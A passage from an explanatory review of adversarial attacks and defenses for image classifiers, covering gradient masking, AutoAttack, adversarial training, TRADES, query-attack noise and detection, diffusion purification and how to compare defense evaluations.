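where L is the loss and rᵢ is the random choice in run i. Noise in the average shrinks with the square root of n, so ten runs cut it by about a factor of three. Athalye and colleagues used ten for stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off neurons at random, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

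Another defense randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizings, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack using many more resizings as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten of ten trials.

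### Published defenses that fell

These techniques came out of a systematic check by Athalye and colleagues of nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers proposing these defenses all claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. Six of those broke completely, with accuracy between 0% and 9% when used without adversarial training. The seventh, Defense-GAN, broke partially, with the attack succeeding on 45% of MNIST images. The two defenses without masking were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it, which kept 15% at half the perturbation budget.

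Adversarial training with thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. The combined model was trained against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist the examples that a stronger attack finds.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- An attack with one large step beats an attack with many small ones.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
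- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

Each sign means that a search has missed something it should have found, but the absence of these signs proves much less. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. The list does not cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned.

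By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defenses from leading conferences and broke all of them using only known techniques. Many of the original teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

Some attacks failed for reasons other than gradient masking. The defense in *The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift suspiciously. The paper reported that this defense detected 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255. Standard attacks could use the model's gradients, but they pursued the wrong goal. They made the model extremely confident in the wrong class, and the defense could detect that confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for changes that gave the image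 the same scores as a genuine picture of another class, and averaged over the noise. Their attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the images.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they examined. If that is right, any fixed test will overrate some defenses.

### AutoAttack and its warning flag

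Croce and Hein accept that a fixed test cannot be the last word, but argue that every defense should at least pass a good one. Their test, AutoAttack, needs no tuning and combines four attacks:

1. **APGD-CE** takes 100 gradient steps to raise the cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best image so far.
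2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with the DLR loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary, again for nine classes.
4. **Square Attack**, the random search described earlier, gets 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack uses the per-image scoring described earlier. The table shows how much a single attack can miss. It gives the accuracy (in %) that Croce and Hein measured on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 for the adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues and for defenses by the teams of Atzmon, Pang and Chan.

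| Defense | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

On the Madry model, the three white-box attacks agree to within half a percentage point, as expected if the gradients are informative. On each of the other models, at least one attack is much less effective than the strongest. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without randomness, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

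For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues later made AutoAttack print a warning when Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the three white-box attacks had left. A further drop that large suggests that the gradients are misleading and that the defense should be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

A defense can trigger this warning and still be robust. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced the model's accuracy to 93.97%, almost a percentage point lower than the 94.88% that remained after the best white-box attack.

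### The k-winners-take-all model

A defense that masks gradients on purpose led to the flag. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to make adversarial examples hard to find, without claiming to remove them. They changed only the activation function, the rule that decides which of a layer's outputs pass to the next layer. They replaced the usual rule, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with k-WTA, which keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all others to zero.

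Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k is 2, so it passes on 3.00 and 2.01 and sets the rest to zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the layer passes on that value instead and sets the second to zero. The next layer then receives a very different input, which can change which values it keeps, and so on through the network. Xiao and colleagues prove that in wide layers such jumps lie close to almost every input. They expected BPDA to fail as well, because it would have to replace every layer with a smooth approximation, and the errors would accumulate.

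They looked for one warning sign, black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, and did not find it. But their only black-box tests were transfer attacks, the strongest of which used a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues reply that such attacks are often weak because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally. The warning sign did not appear because the black-box attack was too weak to do better than the white-box ones.

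Stronger tests gave a very different result. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained k-WTA model with 79.28% clean accuracy, at a budget of 0.031:

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Reported by Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 runs | 7.40% |

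FAB did not fool the model on any image, and Square Attack did better than all the white-box attacks. The last row comes from Croce and colleagues, who restarted Square Attack 30 times from different random points. On such a jagged surface, a single run easily gets stuck, and another may succeed on the same image. So AutoAttack exposed most of the exaggeration but still gave a figure two and a half times too high. At 5,000 queries per run, 30 runs take at most 150,000 queries per image, which would have cost up to about $360 at the Clarifai price mentioned earlier. The defense makes attacks more expensive for an outsider but doesn't stop one who can pay.

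Tramèr and colleagues went further with an attack built for k-WTA. Their plots of the loss near an image showed flat stretches separated by abrupt jumps, even for changes of at most 0.1%. The gradient describes only the stretch where the image lies, so they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained version, and from 13.1% to 0% for one with ordinary training. Adding k-WTA had removed the protection that adversarial training gives by itself.

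### What white-box and black-box results imply about each other

The table sets out what a result on one image, at a fixed budget, shows about attackers of each kind.

| Result | White-box attackers | Black-box attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A proof rules out any adversarial example | cannot succeed | cannot succeed |
| A black-box attack succeeds | can succeed with the same attack | can succeed if they have the same access |
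| A white-box attack succeeds | can succeed | might not find the example |
| A white-box attack fails | might succeed with another attack | might succeed |
| A black-box attack fails | might succeed | might succeed with another attack |

If a black-box attack breaks a defense, a white-box attacker can break it too, but a successful white-box attack doesn't reliably predict that a black-box attack will succeed. Chan's defense keeps 71.43% accuracy against Square Attack, a black-box method, with 5,000 queries, but only 0.26% in a white-box test with AutoAttack. Nearly every image has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, and Square Attack misses most of them with that many queries.

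A defense that makes some white-box attacks fail can still be vulnerable to black-box attacks, and the reverse is also true. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks only if the defense resists every white-box attack, which no list of failed attacks can establish.

The stronger a black-box attack is, the more we learn when it fails. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A transfer test therefore can't normally refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%, which includes most of the honest claims in the table of AutoAttack results.

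### Masking in recent defenses

The problem persists. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error, rewarding the network when it guessed the right label. They compared a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way with the same network trained normally. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated gradient steps described earlier. It used 250 steps and an l2 budget of 7.0, fourteen times the usual budget.

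| Attack | Normal training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| APGD-CE | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| Transfer from the normally trained network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

An advantage of 51 points under PGD shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.5 points under the other attacks. To explain this, Zou and colleagues compared the directions of successive PGD gradients. On the normally trained network, the gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, the cosine is low or even negative, around −0.2, so the steps partly undo one another. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial examples still exist, but they see a practical benefit because PGD remains a common default. However, an attacker can easily switch to a free public tool such as AutoAttack.

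Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a model is free of gradient masking. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some choices of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

The classifier in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to judge. Its artificial neurons behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states, and it is trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, with EOT over 20 runs. It kept 81.81% under Square Attack, which is a black-box attack. Habibi and colleagues cite this as evidence against gradient masking, because the white-box attacks reduced accuracy more.

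But examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a completely different design and no adversarial training, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the white-box result. By the reasoning that Athalye and colleagues applied to thermometer encoding, the white-box attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure. For now, 70.59% is the tighter upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and nobody has reported an attack designed specifically for its oscillators.

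## How the main defenses work

A defense can change how a network is trained, modify the trained network, perturb its outputs, or clean the image before classification. The stage at which a defense acts largely determines which attackers it can stop. Adversarial training tries to leave fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, so it should help against all types of attacker. Adding noise to the outputs doesn't remove adversarial examples and only makes them harder to find by querying.

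| Defense | What it changes | Main cost | Intended attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | the parameters | about ten times the training time, lower clean accuracy | any |
| Additions to a robust model | features or outputs of a trained network | little computation, but a robust model must already exist | any |
| Random noise | the input or hidden features, on every query | some clean accuracy | query attackers |
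| Altered scores | the reported probabilities | unreliable confidence values | score-based attackers |
| Query detection | which queries get an answer | storage and false alarms | query attackers |
| Diffusion purification | the image | many extra network passes per image | any |
| Tuned training settings | learning rate, batch size and similar | a search over settings | transfer and query attackers |

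### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

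Here x is an image, y its label and δ the change. Finding the inner maximum is an attack, and finding the outer minimum trains the network against it. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network.

Training approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated gradient steps described earlier. For CIFAR-10, one update goes as follows:

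1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each to raise the loss, staying within 8/255 of the original.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and adjust θ to lower it.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found its true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

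The method depends on a strong inner attack. To test PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this kind of model. Their own 20-step attack left 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack later left 44.04% on a model from the same team. Training with a single large step is not enough at this budget. Networks trained that way learned to handle the narrow set of examples that one step produces and had no robustness against PGD.

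Robust classification also needs a larger network, because the classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each training image rather than just the images themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. For CIFAR-10 they made the layers ten times wider, but clean accuracy still fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%.

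### TRADES and its trade-off parameter

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that an image can fail to be robust in two ways. The classifier may get it wrong from the start, or it may get it right but with a class boundary inside the budget. Therefore

robust error = natural error + boundary error

where natural error is 1 minus clean accuracy. Lowering one term can raise the other. Imagine inputs on a line, divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every input has a neighbour of the other class within ε, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 50%, because it never changes its mind.

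Their method, TRADES, gives each term its own part of the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output and x′ is any image within the budget. The first part rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images, whatever the label. The parameter β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the weight of the second part. The inner loop is again PGD, but it starts with a tiny random shift because at x′ = x the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

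Raising β buys robustness with clean accuracy. These results are for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step white-box attack at 0.031, or about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only about one. The result of comparing two defenses can therefore depend on the value each team chose for its own parameter.

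Both methods do much better against transfer attacks than against white-box ones, provided the surrogate is an ordinary network. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under perturbations of about 8/255, with β = 1 for TRADES. The robust surrogate for the first model is a separately trained copy of the same network. TRADES is tested with a surrogate trained by Mądry's method.

| Model | Clean | White-box | Transfer, robust surrogate | Transfer, ordinary surrogate |
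|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.3 | 45.8 | 64.2 | 85.6 |
| TRADES | 88.64 | 48.90 | 70.14 | 87.60 |

These models lose less than two points when the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate, but between 18 and 23 points when the surrogate is robust. Djilani and colleagues offer an explanation based on 1,000 ImageNet images. They found that the gradients of robust targets align more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the two robust networks differ greatly in design and size.

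TRADES, entered by Zhang and colleagues, also placed first among about 2,000 submissions in a shared black-box test, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The defended models classified Tiny ImageNet images, returned only labels, and faced the five best attacks from the competition's attack track. On average, the attacks had to make changes 11.41% larger, in l2 distance, to fool the TRADES model than to fool the runner-up.

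### More images, larger models, pretraining and averaging

Networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) examined a leading CIFAR-10 model whose clean accuracy was 99.15% on training images and 93.27% on test images, a gap of about six points. Under a white-box attack, its accuracy was 93.44% on training images and 73.87% on test images, a gap of almost twenty points. More training images should narrow such a gap, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000.

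Image generators can supply the rest. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best model on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. To find out what the extra images and larger networks contribute, they trained eight networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on sets of different sizes and fitted the formula

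loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither touches E. So a small network stops benefiting from more images, and a large one is wasted on few.

Robustness also depends on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measure by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. In their formula, a higher FID changes B and E, so poor images can limit robustness however many there are. Image quality also affects how best to divide computation between network size and the number of images. With the worst generator (FID 35.54), ten times as much computation is best used for a network about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as many images. With a good one (FID 1.76), the factors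 are 3.6 and 2.7. Using such rules, they trained a network a third the size of the previous best method's with the same amount of computation, and it scored about one point higher under AutoAttack.

Pretraining is another way to use outside data. The network first learns from a larger dataset, such as ImageNet, and adversarial training on the smaller dataset then starts from those parameters instead of random ones. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial pretraining on downsampled ImageNet raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten percentage points.

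Weight averaging is nearly free. During training, the defender keeps a second copy of the parameters and updates it after every step:

average ← 0.995 × average + 0.005 × current parameters

The average covers roughly the last 200 steps, so it smooths out the jitter of individual updates, and the defender deploys the average.

Most of the computation in training goes to the inner attack. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, ten attack steps make each training iteration take about nine times as much computation. Training their best CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is a lot for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

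### MeanSparse

Because adversarial training is so expensive, a method that improves an already trained model is attractive. MeanSparse adds a simple rule in front of each activation function. A layer's features come in groups called channels. For every channel, the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. The rule is then:

- if a feature lies within α × σ of μ, replace it with μ
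- otherwise, leave it alone

With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, every value between 0.3 and 0.7 becomes 0.5. Most features usually lie close to their mean, so Amini and colleagues argue that small variations there carry little information about the true class. An attacker can still exploit these variations by shifting many features slightly in a harmful direction. The rule removes these changes unless they move a value outside the band.

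Setting it up takes one pass over the training data, which took less than two minutes for CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half for ImageNet. The defender then tries several values of α and keeps one that raises robustness without hurting clean accuracy. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Amini and colleagues measured:

| α | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Adaptive attack | Square Attack |
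|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.59 | 51.56 | 51.56 | 57.37 |
| 0.20 | 84.32 | 53.89 | 53.56 | 60.30 |
| 0.35 | 83.51 | 55.50 | 55.26 | 61.52 |

The rule is flat near the mean, so it masks gradients there, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Their adaptive attack penalizes changes that the rule would erase, but it recovers only about a quarter of a point. The gain under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also suggests that masking doesn't fully explain the defense's benefit.

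Neither test is conclusive. The rule creates a small jump at each edge of the band, and jumps trapped single runs of Square Attack on the k-winners-take-all model. BPDA with the rule's slope set to 1 would be a more direct test, because the gradient would pass through the flat stretch. Either way, MeanSparse can't replace adversarial training. A normally trained ResNet-18 with the rule reached at most 0.03% accuracy at 4/255.

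### MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS tries to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training gives up. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run a standard network and a robust one side by side and mix their probabilities for each class:

mixed = (1 − α) × standard + α × robust

Here α is a mixing weight of at least one half, unrelated to the α in MeanSparse. The standard network contributes a probability of 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the rest.

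Suppose α is 0.8 and the image shows a cat. An attacker has fooled the standard network completely, so it gives "dog" a probability of 1. The robust network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.25. The mixture gives "cat" 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 and "dog" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40, so it still classifies the image correctly. In general, it does so whenever the robust network gives the correct label a probability more than (1 − α)/α above that of any other label. Here that margin is 0.25.

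On a clean image of a cat, the robust network might give "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.35. If the standard network predicts "cat", the mixture gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.32, which corrects the mistake.

This works only if the robust network's top score leads the next by a wide margin when the network is right and a narrow one when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many robust models, even when comparing correct answers under attack with wrong answers on clean images. To exaggerate it, they put the robust network's raw scores on a standard scale, push low scores toward zero and raise the result to a power. With a power of 3, the lead between scores of 2 and 1 grows from 1 to 7, while the lead between 0.6 and 0.5 shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09. The predicted class stays practically the same, but confident answers gain weight in the mixture and less confident ones lose it.

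The adjustment has three parameters plus α. An attack on 1,000 images first takes one to three hours on a graphics processor, and then a search over 512 combinations takes about ten seconds on a laptop. Running the defense takes more computation, since every image has to pass through two networks.

On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. The all-or-nothing vote has no useful gradient, so a naive white-box attack would fail even if the mixture were not robust. Bai and colleagues therefore measured robust accuracy with a version of AutoAttack that they had strengthened with attacks that work around the missing gradient.

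### Noise against query attacks

A query attacker learns by comparing the classifier's outputs for slightly different images. The defender can disrupt this comparison by adding fresh random noise to every input. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that, in tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even a small amount of noise neutralises most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

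Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, consider that conclusion too optimistic. The defense's effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's test steps. Larger steps make the replies differ by more, so the noise matters less. When the NES attack used steps as large as the defender's noise (0.01 each), it succeeded on almost every CIFAR-10 image. But the benefit of larger steps is limited, because they give a poor estimate of the local slope. On ImageNet, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

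The attacker can also repeat each query and average the replies. Suppose a change to the image lowers the margin between the true class and its closest rival by 0.01, while the noise makes each reply vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two replies then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071, seven times the effect the attacker wants to detect. Averaging M replies for each image divides this by √M:

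| Replies per image (M) | Noise in the difference | Chance of judging the change correctly | Queries per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 56% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 67% | 20 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 84% | 100 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 98% | 400 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many queries. An attack with 500 comparisons needs 1,000 queries without averaging. With M = 200 it needs 200,000, which cost about $480 at the Clarifai price mentioned earlier. But the attacker seldom needs to be nearly certain. Being right 56% of the time is enough to make slow progress, and taking many unreliable steps with few queries each may work better than taking a few reliable steps with many queries each.

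Qin and colleagues found that averaging replies can help or hurt an attack. They limited each attack to 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation size of 0.05 (about 13/255). On CIFAR-10, averaging ten replies cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%. On ImageNet, the same averaging slightly raised the failure rate of NES, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because it left too few queries for the attack's steps.

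Defenses can also add noise inside the network. RSE adds it to the input and to the features at each layer, and PNI combines adversarial training with noise on the input or the parameters. Qin and colleagues compared these with their own input noise on CIFAR-10, tuning the step size and the number of repeats for each of seven attacks. The last column gives the failure rate of the most effective attack against each defense.

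| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Square Attack fails (%) | Best attack fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Input noise | 93.60 | 11.6 | 5.0 (NES) |
| RSE | 84.12 | 24.3 | 22.1 (SignHunter) |
| Larger input noise, after training on noisy images | 92.40 | 37.8 | 37.8 (Square) |
| Adversarial training | 89.48 | 49.9 | 47.6 (SignHunter) |
| PNI | 87.20 | 61.2 | 61.2 (Square) |
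| Adversarial training and larger input noise | 87.40 | 73.0 | 73.0 (Square) |

Input noise alone gives an ordinary network very little protection, since NES still succeeds on 95% of images. Noise is much more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it adds 23 points against Square Attack and lowers clean accuracy by about two points. Adversarially trained networks tolerate noise better, so the defender can use more of it.

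None of this addresses transfer attacks, which Qin and colleagues left out, reasoning that attackers rarely have the target's training data. An attacker who does have it can also run the adaptive surrogate attack. Small noise rarely changes the label a classifier gives an ordinary photograph, so the labels used to train the surrogate would be almost as good as they would be without the noise.

### Altered scores and suspicious queries

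A defender can also change the reported scores without adding noise or changing the winning label. Rounding the scores hides small differences. A more aggressive version divides the range of possible margins into short intervals and reverses the order of the margins within each one, so that a small step toward an error looks like a step away from it. Ordinary users still get the same label but can no longer rely on the exact probabilities.

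If a defense alters a classifier's scores but leaves every label unchanged, an attacker can ignore the scores and use a decision-based attack, which needs only the labels. Such a defense can never be safer than a service that returns only labels. Altered scores can slow an attack, but they can't protect an otherwise weak classifier from a few thousand HopSkipJump queries.

Detection defenses look for the long runs of nearly identical images that query attacks send. In 2020, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing past queries and comparing each new one with them. If an account sends too many similar queries, the service can block it. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long gaps between related queries, which forces the defender to keep and search a very long history.

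An attacker can also adapt the queries to avoid detection. An attack that Ryan Feng and colleagues published in 2023 first probes the detector to learn how similar two images can be without being flagged, then keeps its later queries just far enough apart while still making progress. Against several detectors, it raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. Detection combines well with noise, because averaging out the noise requires many queries with the same or nearly the same image, which a detector can flag. But detection doesn't stop a transfer attack, which may need only one query per image.

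### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove the adversarial change before the classifier sees the image. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. To purify an image x, the defender first adds noise on purpose,

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × z

where z is random Gaussian noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

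With pixel values from −1 to 1 and a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The noise hides the image's fine detail, including the attacker's changes, and the model replaces it with plausible detail. If a is too close to 1, some of the attack remains, and if a is too small, the model may turn a cat into a dog. The classifier needs no retraining, but each prediction requires many passes through a large network.

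Diffusion defenses are hard to attack, and therefore hard to evaluate, because their output is random and computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Early tests used approximate gradients. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim used more accurate gradients and averaged them over many runs. The accuracy of the best-known diffusion defense on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 then fell from a reported 70% or so to around 50%, which is still far above that of an undefended network but no longer better than that of good adversarial training.

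Purifiers based on image compression raise a similar problem, because an attack that works well at one perturbation budget may be too weak at another. In *Keep It Real*, an attack with the true gradient was the best or nearly the best against the most realistic purifier at smaller budgets. At 16/255, an attack with a learned approximation of the gradient sometimes did better, probably because heavily altered images are unlike the images the purifier was trained on, which makes its true gradient less informative.

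### Tuning one network against two attackers

The defense that takes the least extra computation would be to train an ordinary network with better settings. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied how the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size affect robustness to transfer and query attacks, and found that defending against one type of attack requires the opposite settings from defending against the other.

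The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the parameters. Large updates tend to settle in broad valleys of the loss, where the network responds more smoothly to changes in the image. Flipping a smooth network's label takes a larger change, which makes query attacks harder. But surrogates are usually smooth too, so their gradients resemble those of a smooth target and attacks transfer easily. A small learning rate gives a more irregular network, which is more resistant to transfer attacks but less resistant to query attacks.

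The results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, fit this account:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Under transfer attack (%) | Under query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 (the default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |

To find a compromise, Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for each of several arrangements, including groups of networks that average their outputs. The table compares the best combinations with adversarial training. The figures for adversarial training are calculated from the differences that Zimmer and Karame report.

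| Defense | Clean (%) | Transfer (%) | Query (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned network | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven tuned networks, all trained on the full data | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five tuned networks, each trained on a separate share | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Tuning takes little compute. The recommended settings needed 41 passes over the training data, compared with 186 for the default, while adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor. A single tuned network also kept 16 points more accuracy under transfer attack than one protected by JPEG compression of its inputs. But adversarial training was more robust in every comparison, by 21 points on average, although it lowered clean accuracy by one to four points.

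The attackers were also fairly weak. The query attack was Square Attack with a limit of 500 queries, a tenth of its limit in AutoAttack. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with default settings. In Zimmer and Karame's theory, a low learning rate helps because it makes the target's gradients unlike the surrogates', so an attacker might undo part of the gain by training surrogates with a low learning rate too. Zimmer and Karame don't report testing this, or testing surrogates trained on the target's own labels.

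## The case for testing defenses in one environment

Zimmer and Karame ran Square Attack with 500 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255, while Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and a budget of about 13/255. Adversarial training does well in both sets of experiments. But the results don't show whether tuned training settings protect a network better than random noise does, because neither paper tested both defenses under the same attack settings.

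One answer is to put many defenses into a common test environment, where they face the same data, attacker, budget and scoring rule. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Papers differ in data, base network, perturbation budget and attacker, so nobody can compare their numbers directly.
2. Authors tend to attack their own defenses too weakly.
3. A shared environment removes both faults.
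4. What the environment measures is what matters for choosing a defense.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a common test with a weak attacker would treat all defenses alike but overrate most of them.

### Why figures from different papers don't compare

The choice of attack alone can change a defense's result by almost thirty points. Zhang and colleagues tested one TRADES model (β = 6, clean accuracy 84.92%) on CIFAR-10 with several white-box attacks, all at a budget of 0.031. The last row of the table gives RobustBench's AutoAttack result for the same model.

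| Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 81.58 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 81.24 |
| DeepFool | 61.38 |
| Gradient steps with momentum | 57.95 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43 |
| AutoAttack | 53.08 |

A team that ran only L-BFGS or Carlini–Wagner could truthfully have reported robust accuracy above 81%. Under those two attacks, TRADES looks more robust with β = 1 than with β = 6, but under 1,000-step PGD its accuracy is more than seven points lower with β = 1.

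The base network and the training data also affect accuracy under attack. In 2021, Rebuffi's team used one training method, with a million generated images, on four networks of different sizes. On RobustBench, the largest has 64.58% accuracy under attack and the smallest 56.66%. Gowal's team trained one large network design with and without extra images, and its accuracy under attack was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. So when a paper reports an eight-point gain for a new method, the whole gain might come from a bigger network or more data.

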